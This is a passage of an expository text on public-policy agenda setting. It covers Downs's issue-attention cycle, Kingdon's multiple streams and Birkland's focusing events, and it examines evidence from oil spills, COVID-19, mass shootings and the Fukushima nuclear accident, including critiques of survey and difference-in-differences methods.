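Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on the whole federal government. They listed 2,071 changes to federal organisations between March 1933 and July 1982, and sorted them into initiations (a new body), successions (a body that replaces an old one) and terminations. For each policy area, they used 79 Gallup polls to find the decade in which the most people named it as the country's most important problem, and compared that with the decade that had the most organisational changes.

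| Timing of the government's peak | All organisational changes | New bodies only |
|---|---|---|
| Same decade as peak public salience | 7 areas | 5 areas |
| Decade after | 4 areas | 4 areas |
| Decade before | 1 area | 3 areas |

Peters and Hogwood found that government activity peaked in the same decade as public salience, or one decade later, in eleven of the twelve areas. If the peaks had fallen at random across the five decades, this would have happened in about four. The result is decent evidence for the fourth link, in which demand becomes policy, although they measured salience, not demand.

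This evidence is still only decent. Because it is grouped by decade, an agency that Congress created in 1961 and public alarm that began in 1969 would count as simultaneous. For the environment, Peters and Hogwood place the peak in salience in the 1960s and the peak in government activity in the 1970s, but polls show concern surging in 1969 and 1970, on the boundary between the two decades. Wars and depressions can also move the public and the government together, without either following the other.

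They also tested whether activity stays higher after a peak. In five policy areas, it was on average 66 percent higher after the peak decade than before. But their periods are unequal, because the "1930s" starts in March 1933 and the "1970s" runs to the middle of 1982. Dividing their counts by the number of years changes the result for one area, transport, where organisations changed about 2.2 times a year before their peak and 1.8 times a year after it. Welfare organisations still fit Downs's prediction, changing about once a year before their peak in the 1960s and twice a year after it.

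Downs left it unclear whether people learn the cost of a solution before or after the government acts. Peters and Hogwood point out that the order matters a lot. If people learn the cost afterwards, the surge of interest has already produced agencies whose staff and clients may resist cuts. The naive enthusiasm of Downs's second stage could then do lasting good by getting these institutions built.

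An agency can survive but stop correcting the harm, and a count of organisations would still include it. The political scientist Marver Bernstein argued in 1955 that regulatory commissions, as they age, eventually give in to the industries they regulate.

### Reading a concern series

To judge whether a rise in concern has lasted:

1. Find answers to one unchanged question, starting several years before the peak. For salience, the Policy Agendas Project has turned Gallup's "most important problem" answers into yearly figures, which Lavertu used to follow 19 issues from 1947 to 1992.
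2. Average several polls from before the peak to get the old level, B. Call the peak K. Average several polls from two or more years after the peak to get the new level, A. The share of the rise that lasted is (A − B) ÷ (K − B). If 20 percent worried before, 50 percent at the peak and 29 percent afterwards, 30 percent of the rise lasted.
3. Disregard small gaps. Between two polls of 1,000 people each, chance alone can produce a difference of about 4 points.
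4. Check whether worry was already rising before the peak. If it was, a higher level later may only continue the old trend.
5. Check whether a new shock arrived in the meantime. If it did, A may measure a second peak.
6. Compare worry with salience, and both with an independent measure of the harm.

Two years is a rule of thumb. It should be long enough for the original burst of news to end, and anyone with a longer series should use it. The comparisons in the last step can come out in several ways:

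| Two or more years after the peak | The harm is as bad or worse | The harm has shrunk |
|---|---|---|
| Worry and salience are both above their old levels | The rise has lasted | Concern has outlived some of its cause |
| Only worry is above its old level | Worry has lasted, but other problems rank higher | Worry has lasted, perhaps because few people have heard of the improvement |
| Both are back at their old levels | The rise was a passing one | People may have relaxed because the problem is smaller |

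The bottom right-hand cell would be good news. Johnson and colleagues (2005) compared American states over time and found that concern fell when environmental policy came with a real improvement in water pollution. To anyone who looked only at the polls, the public would have seemed to be losing interest.

Low salience is harder to interpret than low worry. Thingfinder observes that the economy is a perennial concern in Gallup's "most important problem" answers, while most other issues come and go. Gallup asks each person for a single problem, so when a recession starts, the environment can lose half its mentions without anybody worrying less about it. According to Resources' *Public opinion on the environment*, the environment ranks low because nearly all Americans came to agree that they wanted it clean, then left the means to their elected representatives and turned to other things. Ansolabehere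 and Konisky give a less reassuring explanation. They report that more than 80 percent of Americans worried at least a fair amount about air pollution, water pollution and toxic waste, but few were willing to spend much to tackle climate change.

Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reviews a decade of polls, starting in 1965, when Gallup showed Americans a list of ten problems and asked which three the government should attend to most. Only 17 percent chose air and water pollution, which came ninth. In April 1970, just after the first Earth Day, 53 percent chose pollution. Gallup had apparently not asked the question again by 1977, so nobody can calculate how much of that 36-point rise lasted.

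Telling whether concern has lasted takes more than one kind of survey question. When pollsters asked people to name the biggest problems without prompting, pollution had largely disappeared from the answers by 1977, so by that measure the decline Downs predicted came quickly. But in Harris polls, the share of people who called air pollution "very serious" rose from 34 percent in 1973 to 66 percent in 1976. In 1977, after five years of vast increases in spending, 47 percent still said the government spent too little on the environment, while 11 percent said it spent too much.

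Those answers belong in the middle row of the table. They fit Hilgartner and Bosk better than Downs, because bored or discouraged people would not have worried more, and because inflation, unemployment and the energy crisis had pushed pollution aside. Worry also seems to have held up later. Dunlap and Scarce (1991), in *Environmental problems and protection*, reported that support for environmental protection had persisted and then risen substantially, though they were writing close to another peak, in 1992, in Gallup's "too little" answers.

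The last comparison, between concern and the harm itself, suggests that public concern did not closely follow the harm. American air did not become twice as dirty between 1973 and 1976. In 1976, nearly six in ten people told Harris that the country was making progress against pollution, even though two-thirds of the public called it very serious that year.

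## How to judge whether an event can put an issue on the agenda

Attention to air pollution has at times varied a lot while measured pollution changed very little, so events might set off the surges in attention rather than the harm itself. A spill, a crash or an earthquake can draw a whole country's attention to one problem, but many disasters lead to nothing. The American political scientists John Kingdon and Thomas Birkland tried to explain which ones get a problem onto the agenda, the short list of matters that officials are seriously working on. They also tried to explain what else a government needs before it acts.

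### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon interviewed people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and published his account in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He rejected the orderly picture in which officials notice a problem, experts devise solutions and politicians choose the best one. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, describe his alternative, in which three streams of activity run separately and in no fixed order:

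- Problems. Officials could attend to a long list of problems but take up only a few. A problem may reach them through an indicator (a regularly published statistic, such as the unemployment rate), through feedback on an existing programme, or through a focusing event.
- Policies. Civil servants, academics and lobbyists pass proposals around for years, trimming them until they look workable, affordable and acceptable to voters and politicians. Many of these proposals began as answers to some other problem.
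- Politics. Elections change who holds power, interest groups push for or against change, and politicians form a view of the "national mood", which is their impression of what the public wants.

A policy window opens when the streams meet, meaning that officials are paying attention to the problem, a workable solution exists and they have a reason to adopt it. In this account, public concern affects policy largely through politicians' impression of it, and even strong concern achieves little if nobody has a proposal ready. Cairney and Zahariadis, drawing on Kingdon, add that attention may last only when policymakers know that a solution already exists. A slow harm that nobody yet knows how to fix may therefore lose their attention quickly.

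Advocates therefore prepare early. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" keep a favoured solution ready and wait, sometimes for years, for a problem to attach it to. Most policy windows close before anyone uses them. A summary from Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, gives the usual reasons: the problem seems fixed, people decide that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) describes how opponents also try to slow everything down until discussion turns from alarm to cost, the third stage of Downs's cycle.

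Kingdon's streams are much easier to identify after a law has passed than before, because by then a researcher can always point to a problem, a solution and some political will. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a review that counted 311 applications of Kingdon's approach between 2000 and 2014, but they think few of these studies stay faithful to the original concepts, and they ask whether the approach can become more than a flexible metaphor. Birkland defined one part of it, the focusing event, precisely enough to test.

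### Birkland's checklist

Kingdon had used "focusing event" for a disaster, for a symbol that catches on and even for a politician's personal experience. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, kept only the disasters and similar shocks. His definition has five parts, each of which helps an event to attract attention:

1. The event is sudden. Neither side in a dispute can plan for it, and people discover the problem all at once. Suddenness also lets officials blame chance instead of their own neglect, which may make them readier to discuss what happened.
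2. It is relatively rare. People get used to a common misfortune, and specialists learn little from one more example of it.
3. It does harm, or reveals a harm that could come. Advocates can then present it as proof that the existing policy has failed.
4. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or group. A plane crash kills many people at one spot in one moment, so it gets more attention than road deaths scattered over a year, although flying is safer than driving.
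5. The public and policymakers learn of it at nearly the same time. Officials and companies have no head start in which to play it down or agree on a story.

Birkland calls an event that meets these conditions a *potential* focusing event, because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will draw. He looks for effects over the following two years. Very similar events can have very different results. In UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?*, the political scientist Amber Boydstun discusses the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer in 2020. There was a shocking video, but she sees no difference between the underlying nature of this case and that of the many other police killings of unarmed Black men, almost none of which received comparable coverage. Researchers can use the checklist to identify candidate events, but it is a poor way to predict which of them will draw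 attention.

A slow, diffuse harm meets few of the criteria on the list, almost by definition. It is not sudden, it is not concentrated in one place or group, and specialists usually know about it long before anyone else. But it can produce an event that meets more of them. A small fire on the Cuyahoga River in Ohio in June 1969 became the national symbol of water pollution, at a time when Americans were already uneasy about the environment. The river had caught fire about a dozen times before, and a fire in 1952 had done far more damage.

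That fits Kingdon's view that symbols reinforce a worry people already have in a vaguer form. In his interviews, the CAT scanner, an expensive new imaging machine, had come to stand for the rising cost of medicine. Birkland proposes to drop symbols from the definition of a focusing event because they have no clear time or place, which makes sense if the aim is to count events. But for slow harms, symbols may matter more than disasters do.

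### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

In *After Disaster*, Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that each leads to a different kind of politics. Part of the difference is whether organised specialists already have proposals. Seismologists and engineers had long pressed for safer buildings, and Congress set up a national earthquake programme in 1977. Hurricanes do more damage in most years, but no equally organised group of specialists campaigned on them, and Congress created a similar programme for windstorms only in 2004. Politics after hurricanes has mostly been about relief.

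Oil spills are the clearest example of successful focusing events. On 24 March 1989, the tanker *Exxon Valdez* hit a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years, partly because members disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state rules on who pays. In 1986, it had created a clean-up fund but not passed the law needed to use it. Kingdon's policy stream therefore already contained proposals, and the spill supplied the problem. President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, seventeen months after the accident. It made polluters liable for clean-up costs, opened the fund, phased in double hulls for tankers and let states keep their stricter rules.

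The setting helped, because television showed oiled birds and sea mammals in a place that Americans thought of as pristine. Birkland suspects that the same spill in an industrial harbour would have looked like further damage to an already damaged place. After the spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often and named particular spills, while oil companies testified less often and spoke of spills in general. Birkland also wonders whether the accident would have had so much influence twenty years earlier, when broadcasters could not send pictures from Alaska so easily. The blowout off Santa Barbara, California, in January 1969 gives some reason to think that it could have, since it became a national story with the television of the day. But Prince William Sound is much more remote than Santa Barbara, which is close to Los Angeles.

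Birkland found that the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had less concrete legislative results than the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, even though it sounds at least as alarming. In March 1979, a nuclear reactor there lost coolant and part of its fuel melted. The accident was sudden, rare, local and soon public, and it showed that something much worse could happen. But it did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. The nuclear industry was much more willing to talk about its accident than the oil industry was to talk about *Exxon Valdez*, and argued that the plant's backup systems had worked. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already far apart, and because there was so little to see, each side could find support for its view in the accident.

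Anyone who claims that an event changed policy should first check whether the change had already begun. Baumgartner and Jones, whose history of the American nuclear industry Birkland relies on, found that the old pro-nuclear alliance of regulators and members of Congress had collapsed by 1974. That was five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people credit with ending the industry's growth.

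When a harm leaves no visible damage, people can agree that something happened and still disagree completely about whether it was a failure, as they did after Three Mile Island.

### When the available solution is the wrong one

Advocates use events to promote solutions they already favored, so an event may produce a law that has little to do with its causes. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 got weapons past airport security and broke into cockpits that did not lock. Congress later addressed both faults, but one of its earliest responses was the Patriot Act, which widened powers to investigate and prosecute terrorism. According to Birkland, conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks started work more than a year later and reported in 2004, when most of the big decisions had already been made.

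After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress moved FEMA, the federal disaster agency, into a new Department of Homeland Security that concentrated on terrorism. This probably made the country less safe from natural disasters. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* (2009) that the attacks gave little reason to rebuild emergency management, because rescuers in New York and at the Pentagon had performed well under extreme conditions. Work that limits damage from floods and storms, such as stricter building codes or keeping houses off flood plains, lost attention and money. This decline had begun earlier in 2001, when the Bush administration cancelled FEMA's main programme for such work, and the attacks sped it up. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the administration argued that a storm of that size would have overwhelmed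 any agency, while several disaster researchers thought the old FEMA would have done better.

School shootings show a different limit. After the 1999 killings at Columbine High School in Colorado, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, video games, music, lax parents and underfunded schools. Congress approved harsher penalties and more money for school security, largely because it had the power to legislate on them. The Constitution makes it hard for Congress to restrict entertainment, and states and towns run the schools. The harm was highly visible and drew intense attention, which was enough for the first part of the optimistic reply. But the fifth link, in which policy reduces the harm, depends on whether the laws Congress can pass are effective.

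### Scoring COVID-19

The pandemic dominated politics even though it didn't look much like the disasters Birkland studied. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), which Birkland co-wrote, compared it part by part with the definition of a focusing event.

| Condition | COVID-19 in the United States |
|---|---|
| Sudden | No. China reported a cluster of infections on 31 December 2019, and the first known spread within American communities came in late February |
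| Relatively rare | Yes |
| Harmful, or revealing future harm | Yes, and new harms kept appearing |
| Concentrated on a place or group | No. The disease was worldwide, although it hit some groups much harder |
| Known to the public and policymakers at nearly the same time | No. American health agencies were responding in early January, but widespread news coverage began only in February and March |

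Some of these verdicts are debatable. The *New York Times* reported the outbreak on 6 January, so attentive readers were only days behind the officials. And the crisis did feel sudden to many Americans in the second week of March, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on the same day that professional basketball shut down. An event that unfolds slowly for people who watch the figures can still seem sudden to everyone else. This could help a slow harm reach the agenda, although it depends on most people noticing the harm late.

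DeLeo and colleagues measured attention by searching for five terms: COVID-19, SARS, avian influenza, swine flu and Ebola. Over 103 quarters, from the start of 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, they counted entries in the *Congressional Record*, which reports what members say on the floor of Congress, and *New York Times* stories with one of the terms in the headline or opening paragraphs. They then used a regression to relate the counts to the number of human cases in six outbreaks, with each outbreak scaled by its standard deviation, a measure of how much the number of cases varied.

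For each standard deviation of COVID cases (about 1.73 million), they report coefficients of 0.706 for Congress and 3.394 for the newspaper, and read these as rises of almost 70 percent and more than 300 percent. That reading seems to be a mistake. They used negative binomial regression, a method for counts, which normally predicts the logarithm of the count:

log(expected count) = a + b × (cases, in standard deviations)

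On this scale, one more standard deviation multiplies the count by e^b, where e is about 2.718. The intercepts, a, show that the scale is indeed logarithmic. If it were an ordinary scale, the model would predict about 3 congressional entries in a quarter with average numbers of cases, when the real average was 40. On a logarithmic scale, it predicts e^3.238, or about 25, which is plausible. The COVID effects are therefore e^0.706, or about 2 times as many entries in Congress, and e^3.394, or about 30 times as many newspaper stories. The other outbreaks convert in the same way:

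| Outbreak | One standard deviation of cases | Entries in Congress | *New York Times* stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 1,729,032 | × 2.0 | × 30 |
| SARS | 685 | × 1.2 (weak evidence) | × 1.4 |
| Ebola, 2014 | 1,526 | × 1.1 (could be chance) | × 1.5 |
| Avian influenza | 8 | × 1.4 | × 1.2 (could be chance) |

Even the corrected newspaper figure cannot hold for the whole pandemic. Only three of the 103 quarters contain any COVID cases, so the worst of them must be at least 5.9 standard deviations above zero. A 30-fold increase for each standard deviation would imply hundreds of millions of times the usual coverage, but the newspaper ran only about 19,000 stories on all these diseases in the entire period. Coverage probably shot up while cases were still few and then levelled off. The coefficient is good evidence that attention surged enormously, but not of the surge's exact size.

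The avian influenza row is the most interesting one for slow harms. Eight extra human cases, none of them American, coincided with about 40 percent more entries in Congress. The cases served as a warning, because avian influenza killed about half the people known to have caught it and scientists feared that it would start to spread between humans. Members were clearly not responding to damage already done. But experts had to explain why eight cases mattered, because few voters could have worked that out from the number.

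### Relief during a crisis, prevention after it

Congress passed eleven laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020. They included $8.3 billion for the public health response and $2 trillion in economic relief. According to DeLeo and colleagues, these laws paid for testing, treatment, loans and benefits, or made existing programmes more flexible, and did not try to prevent another pandemic. Congress did learn quickly about running a relief programme. When small businesses complained about the conditions for turning their emergency loans into grants, it loosened the rules within about ten weeks.

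Congress could hardly be expected to put the next pandemic first while people were dying of COVID-19. DeLeo and colleagues expected broader reform once the disease receded, and some followed. In December 2022, almost three years after the first American case, Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act as part of a very large spending bill and set up a White House office for pandemic preparedness. A researcher who looked only at the two years after an event, as Birkland usually does, would have missed this reform.

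DeLeo and colleagues concluded that indicators and focusing events are not really separate things. When cases pile up fast enough, the statistic itself becomes the event. They noticed that people seemed to pay less attention to the daily count than to milestones such as 100,000 cases or a million. They sort crises by how fast the harm builds up and how long it lasts:

| | Lasts weeks or a couple of months | Lasts many months or years |
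|---|---|---|
| Builds up gradually | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s: little attention in Washington | Avian influenza: officials use the time to prepare |
| Builds up rapidly | SARS in 2003: a burst of attention that soon fades, with little learning | COVID-19: the issue takes over the agenda and opens several windows, mostly for relief |

Slow harms belong in the top right-hand cell, where the record is better than the checklist would suggest. The threat of avian influenza led American officials to reorganise their plans for managing a health emergency and revise the liability laws for vaccines, without a disaster. These changes prepared for a feared event but did not address whatever made such viruses likely to appear. In this scheme, "gradually" means over many months or a few years, so a harm that takes thirty years to build up is well outside anything that DeLeo and colleagues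 studied. Their four cells also come only from infectious diseases, which health agencies count every week, while many slow harms have no weekly count.

### One event or several

Kingdon suspected that an event is more likely to put an issue on the agenda when similar events happen around the same time. His interviewees in transport policy mentioned air crashes only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and the loss of a DC-10 in Chicago the following May. People can dismiss one crash as a fluke, but two in a few months look like a trend. Even the *Exxon Valdez* spill was followed by others while Congress was working on the oil-spill bill. In June 1989, three more vessels spilled oil within about a day of one another, off Rhode Island, in the Delaware River and in the Houston Ship Channel.

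In *An Assessment of Aggregate Focusing Events, Disaster Experience, and Policy Change*, O'Donovan (2017) examined what led American states to adopt policies for buying out flood-prone land. She had argued that the accumulation of disasters matters more than their rarity, and she built indices of the disasters each state had been through in the previous ten years. She found that single focusing events in the classic sense could trigger policy change. In an exploratory part of the analysis, she found that the events of the previous three years taken together could also do so. DeLeo and colleagues later cited her for the claim that one-off events tend not to open policy windows at all, which goes beyond what she found.

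The combined effect gives some support to the optimistic reply, since a slow harm is more likely to produce a series of small incidents than one great disaster. But three years is a short time for the effect to last, so a state that flooded once a decade would start almost from nothing each time.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* makes a much broader comparison, covering 85 countries over eight years. Neither the number nor the severity of natural disasters made much difference to changes in a country's policy for reducing disaster risk, after allowing for national income, the type of disaster and how good the policy was to begin with. Eight years may be too short for some reforms, and a national score could miss a local change like a state's land purchases. Still, if frequent disasters reliably led governments to prepare, the comparison should have shown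 some sign of it.

Lack of money may be one reason why it did not. *Defocusing Disasters?* (Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet, 2026) presents a mathematical model of climate policy in which a disaster makes people more aware of climate risk, so that cutting emissions looks more worthwhile, but also destroys output and leaves the government with a bill for rebuilding. If these economic costs are large enough, attention rises but policy does not follow. The model shows that this could happen but does not estimate how often it does. It applies most clearly to poor countries, which have the least money to spare after a disaster.

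Repetition could also wear out public attention. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, published in the *Review of Policy Research* in 2026, compares Google searches over a one-year period for 18 hurricanes, six from before the COVID-19 pandemic, six during it and six after. Public attention was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. The paper's proposed explanation is that the flood of information and misinformation, together with political polarisation, has left people less responsive to disasters and to the stories advocates tell about them.

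The fall in searches is easier to accept than the explanation that people have grown numb to hurricanes. Six hurricanes is a small sample, and one storm that hits a big city can outweigh several that hit sparsely populated areas. People may also have switched from Google to social media or weather apps to follow storms, which would lower the search figures even if they had not grown numb. Some people who search for a hurricane may only want practical information, such as whether to board up their windows.

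## How to measure what an event does to opinion, and for how long

Google searches show that people looked something up after a hurricane, but not whether the storm changed what they want from government. A single poll taken after the storm can't show that either. If it finds that 60 percent of people want stricter building rules, the figure might have been the same the week before. If a poll from two years earlier found 52 percent, support may have been rising since then for reasons unrelated to the storm, or the two pollsters may have worded the question differently. The storm may also have changed who answers, since people who have lost their homes are hard to reach.

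To find out what the event did, researchers have to estimate what people would have said without it. Two designs do this fairly well.

### Comparing people just before and just after

Sometimes an event happens while a survey is already under way. Nobody chose the interview dates with the event in mind, so people interviewed in the days before it should resemble those interviewed in the days after, and any difference in their answers probably comes from the event. Researchers still need to check that the two groups match in age, education and party, because people who answer at once may differ from those who answer after several reminders. They also need to check that nothing else important happened that week.

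The comparison is convincing because the window is short, but a short window captures only the immediate reaction. Interviews three months later could show whether the change lasted. By then, though, prices, elections and other news will have moved opinion too. Evidence on how long an effect lasts is therefore usually weaker than evidence that it occurred.

### Comparing places near and far

The other design, difference in differences, compares the change in opinion near the event with the change elsewhere. In this invented example, a chemical plant explodes, and pollsters ask people whether they want stricter safety rules.

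| Want stricter rules (invented figures) | A year before | Just before | A year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 miles | 47% | 50% | 58% |
| Elsewhere | 44% | 44% | 49% |
| Gap | 3 points | 6 points | 9 points |

In the year after the explosion, support rises by 8 points nearby and by 5 points elsewhere. Subtracting the second rise from the first gives an effect of 3 points and removes anything that moved both groups equally, such as a new president or a national campaign.

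But this comparison works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the explosion. In this example they probably wouldn't have, because the gap had already grown by 3 points in the year before. If it kept growing at that rate, it would have reached 9 points anyway, and living near the explosion made no difference.

The design also misses any effect that reaches everybody. If people elsewhere changed their minds because they saw the explosion on television, their 5-point change is part of the effect, but the subtraction removes it. A before-and-after comparison would include it.

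Unequal trends have misled researchers. Several studies of American elections concluded that a mass shooting raises the Democratic vote in the county where it happens. Hassell and Holbein (2024), in *Navigating Potential Pitfalls in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, reproduced gains of 2.6 to 8.7 points with the usual method. But they showed that counties with shootings had already been moving towards the Democrats, while other counties had been moving towards the Republicans. After allowing for those trends, they found little evidence of a large effect. Without that correction, one version of the method implied, implausibly, that a shooting was still adding 13 points to the Democratic vote 28 years later.

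*Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (2023) reanalyzes 49 studies from leading journals. Many had no good evidence that the trends they compared were parallel, or had too little data to detect a realistic effect.

An event that changes public opinion can still fail to correct a harm, for three reasons. The effect can fade, which researchers can detect only through repeated interviews. The parties can move in opposite directions, which an average would hide, so researchers need to estimate the effect separately for each party. Or the event can lead to relief for the victims instead of prevention, and a general question about "doing more" does not distinguish between the two.

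### Mass shootings and support for gun control

Mass shootings in the United States are sudden, horrifying and heavily reported, so they should be a favourable case for finding that visible harm creates demand for correction. Newman and Hartman (2017), in *Mass Shootings and Public Support for Gun Control*, measured how far 53,775 Americans surveyed in 2010 lived from the nearest mass shooting since 1966. Controlling for party, income, local gun shops and many other factors, they estimated that someone in a zip code with a shooting had a 39 percent chance of wanting stricter gun laws, compared with 32 percent for someone living farthest from one.

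That 7-point difference compares two extremes. The most distant respondents lived in Alaska, up to 870 miles from a shooting, while the average distance was 84 miles. The statistical evidence is also borderline, because the estimate is 1.94 standard errors from zero, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. Using the average distance to the nearest two or three shootings gave clearer results. Local gun culture seemed to matter far more, with a fall of about 40 points from the areas with the fewest gun shops per head to those with the most.

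A single survey cannot show whether shootings changed anyone's mind, so Newman and Hartman also used a panel of 9,500 people who answered the same question in 2010 and 2012. The 621 who had a mass shooting within 100 miles between the two interviews became about 6 points more likely to want stricter laws than others who had started with the same view. In the larger 2010 survey, Democrats and Republicans did not differ significantly in their response. The link between distance and opinion held for shootings more than ten years old, but not for those more than twenty years old. If this is right, the effect of a shooting is modest but unusually long-lasting.

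David Barney and Brian Schaffner looked at the same panel, with a third round of interviews from 2014, and reached a different conclusion. They counted people as exposed if a shooting happened nearby between their interviews, and compared each person's answers with their earlier ones. The average effect was close to zero because, as Tufts Now's *Why Mass Shootings Don't Lead to Gun Control* (2019) describes it, Democrats moved towards stricter laws and Republicans towards looser ones.

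The dispute is over who counts as exposed. In their reply, *Accounting for Pre-Treatment Exposure in Panel Data* (2019), Newman and Hartman noted that 70 percent of the 2,592 people Barney and Schaffner counted as exposed had already lived near another mass shooting in the previous ten years. If the first shooting has the largest effect, many of these people had changed their minds before the study began. When Newman and Hartman left out everyone exposed in the previous five years, they found the effect again. The odds of a person supporting stricter laws rose by 27 or 41 percent, depending on the model, or about 6 or 8 percentage points for someone who started with a 40 percent chance of supporting them.

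But when they left out everyone exposed in the previous *ten* years, the 27 percent rise shrank to 5 percent, which could be chance. If earlier shootings were hiding the effect, removing more of them should have made it clearer. The sample was not much smaller either, with 775 exposed people instead of 928. The result depends heavily on this one choice, so it is weak evidence. Their defence, if correct, would also weaken the optimistic reply, because a harm that becomes visible through repeated incidents would change people's minds mainly the first time.

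Both sides were working with interviews two years apart. *The Effect of Real-World Events on Political Attitudes and Preference Intensity* (Baxter-King, 2024) used much better data, nearly 500,000 interviews from a weekly survey that ran from July 2019 to January 2021, a period with ten mass shootings. Baxter-King used both designs. Among people living within ten miles of a shooting, support for gun control changed by −0.4 points over the next 20 weeks compared with similar people far away, and the data rule out a rise of more than about 0.9 points. Nationally, he compared the 16 days before each shooting with the 16 days after and found no shift in support among Americans as a whole or within either party, so there was no sign that the parties moved apart.

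The weight people gave to gun policy did rise after gunmen attacked people in El Paso, Texas, and Dayton, Ohio, on 3 and 4 August 2019. The attacks received exceptional news coverage. Baxter-King measured this weight by asking people to choose between packages of policies. After the two attacks, they became about 4 points more likely to choose a package that included a gun policy they favoured. A shooting in Odessa, Texas, four weeks later had no such effect, although it killed or injured dozens of people.

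This is the best evidence on the question, and it suggests that shootings now change few minds. It is weaker evidence about earlier shootings, which could have moved people more. By 2019, Americans had lived through Columbine, Sandy Hook and many other shootings, and most had probably settled what they thought about guns.

### What happens after the attention

People who already hold an opinion can become more active without overall opinion changing. Reny, Newman and colleagues (2023), in *Public mass shootings cause large surges in Americans' engagement with gun policy*, collected daily figures on searches, tweets, petitions and donations. After heavily reported shootings, searches and online discussion rose on both sides of the gun debate, but petition signatures and donations to campaign groups rose only for gun control. Shootings that got little national coverage mostly had no effect.

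Opponents of gun control also respond to shootings. Baldwin, Iwasaki and Donohue (2025) found that pro-gun political action committees gave 30 percent more to House candidates in districts that had a fatal school shooting. They gave no more after non-fatal school shootings or other mass shootings, which suggests that they spent where they expected a political threat.

*The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019; journal version 2020) applied difference in differences to 20,409 state gun bills from 1990 to 2014. In the year after a mass shooting, legislators in the affected state introduced 15 percent more gun bills, or about 2.4 extra bills in an average state. An extra hour of gun-related news on the national evening programmes was associated with a further 13 percent increase.

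Luca and colleagues found that where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws loosening gun restrictions rose by 115 percent in the year after a shooting. They found no significant change in laws that tightened restrictions, or in either kind of law under Democratic control. Their estimates for tightening laws are too imprecise to rule out a real effect, partly because they could confidently classify only 37 percent of the laws as loosening or tightening. Tightening laws did increase under both parties after shootings that killed ten or more people, but that finding is based on only 11 cases.

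People who agree that a harm is terrible can still demand opposite responses to it. Republican legislators had a reason to loosen gun laws, since many of them believe that armed citizens stop attackers. In February 2018, a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. Within a month, the state's Republican legislature raised the minimum age for buying a rifle to 21. The following year, it let classroom teachers carry guns. Both laws were sincere attempts to prevent another shooting.

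The partisan conflict that splits the public may also keep an issue in the news. The political scientist Danny Hayes, in remarks quoted by John Sides after the Sandy Hook shooting in 2012, argued that journalists find it hard to build a story around consensus, so policy issues stay in the news only while the parties are fighting over them.

The most useful comparison for slow harms is between mass shootings and ordinary gun homicides, because the weapon, the country and the legislatures are the same. Mass shootings accounted for about 0.13 percent of American gun deaths in the period. Luca and colleagues estimate that it would take roughly 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides, which come one at a time, to produce as many new bills as one death in a mass shooting. The victims differ in other ways too, so suddenness may not explain the whole gap.

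### Nuclear power after Fukushima

On 11 March 2011, a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. People around the world saw the same pictures in the same week, yet public opinion and policy changed in some countries but not in others.

| Country | Opinion | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Support fell from 62 to 39 percent in a WIN-Gallup poll | Every reactor was offline by May 2012; restarts under new rules began in 2015 |
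| Germany | Environmental worry rose | Eight reactors closed for good in 2011 and the last three in 2023 |
| Italy | 94 percent of voters rejected a return to nuclear power in June 2011 | The government dropped its plans |
| Britain | Support for new reactors fell from 47 to 36 percent, then reached 50 percent by December 2011, according to Ipsos MORI | Plans for new reactors continued |
| United States | 57 percent favoured nuclear power both just before the accident and a year later, according to Gallup | Regulators approved two new reactors in Georgia in February 2012 |

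Most of these figures come from ordinary polls and have the weaknesses described above. The Japanese "before" figure is especially doubtful because WIN-Gallup asked people after the accident what they had thought earlier. The German evidence is better because it comes from long-running household surveys. *How natural disasters can affect environmental concerns, risk aversion, and even politics* (Goebel, Krekel and colleagues, 2015) used such surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain, and found that environmental concern rose significantly among Germans, then eased after the government closed the oldest reactors. The thermostatic model predicts this pattern, although worry might have faded by itself.

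Germany was unusually ready to change course after the Fukushima accident. It had a strong anti-nuclear movement, a Green party with seats in parliament and a 2002 phase-out law, which Angela Merkel's government had weakened only months before the accident. An important state election also took place sixteen days after the tsunami. In Kingdon's terms, a solution was already available. Italy had also given up nuclear power once already, after Chernobyl. In Britain, the main parties mostly accepted new reactors to cut carbon emissions, so worried voters had few prominent politicians to follow. The accident seems to have changed policy where a large part of the public and the political class already wanted the change.

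The effects also lasted for very different lengths of time. In Britain, opinion had recovered within nine months. In Japan, no *Asahi Shimbun* poll found a majority in favour of restarting reactors until February 2023, although voters had returned the Liberal Democratic Party, the most pro-nuclear of the large parties, to power in December 2012. In Germany, the phase-out policy lasted longer than public support for it. When the last three reactors closed in April 2023, after a year of high energy prices, 59 percent of Germans told the broadcaster ARD's pollsters that the phase-out was wrong.

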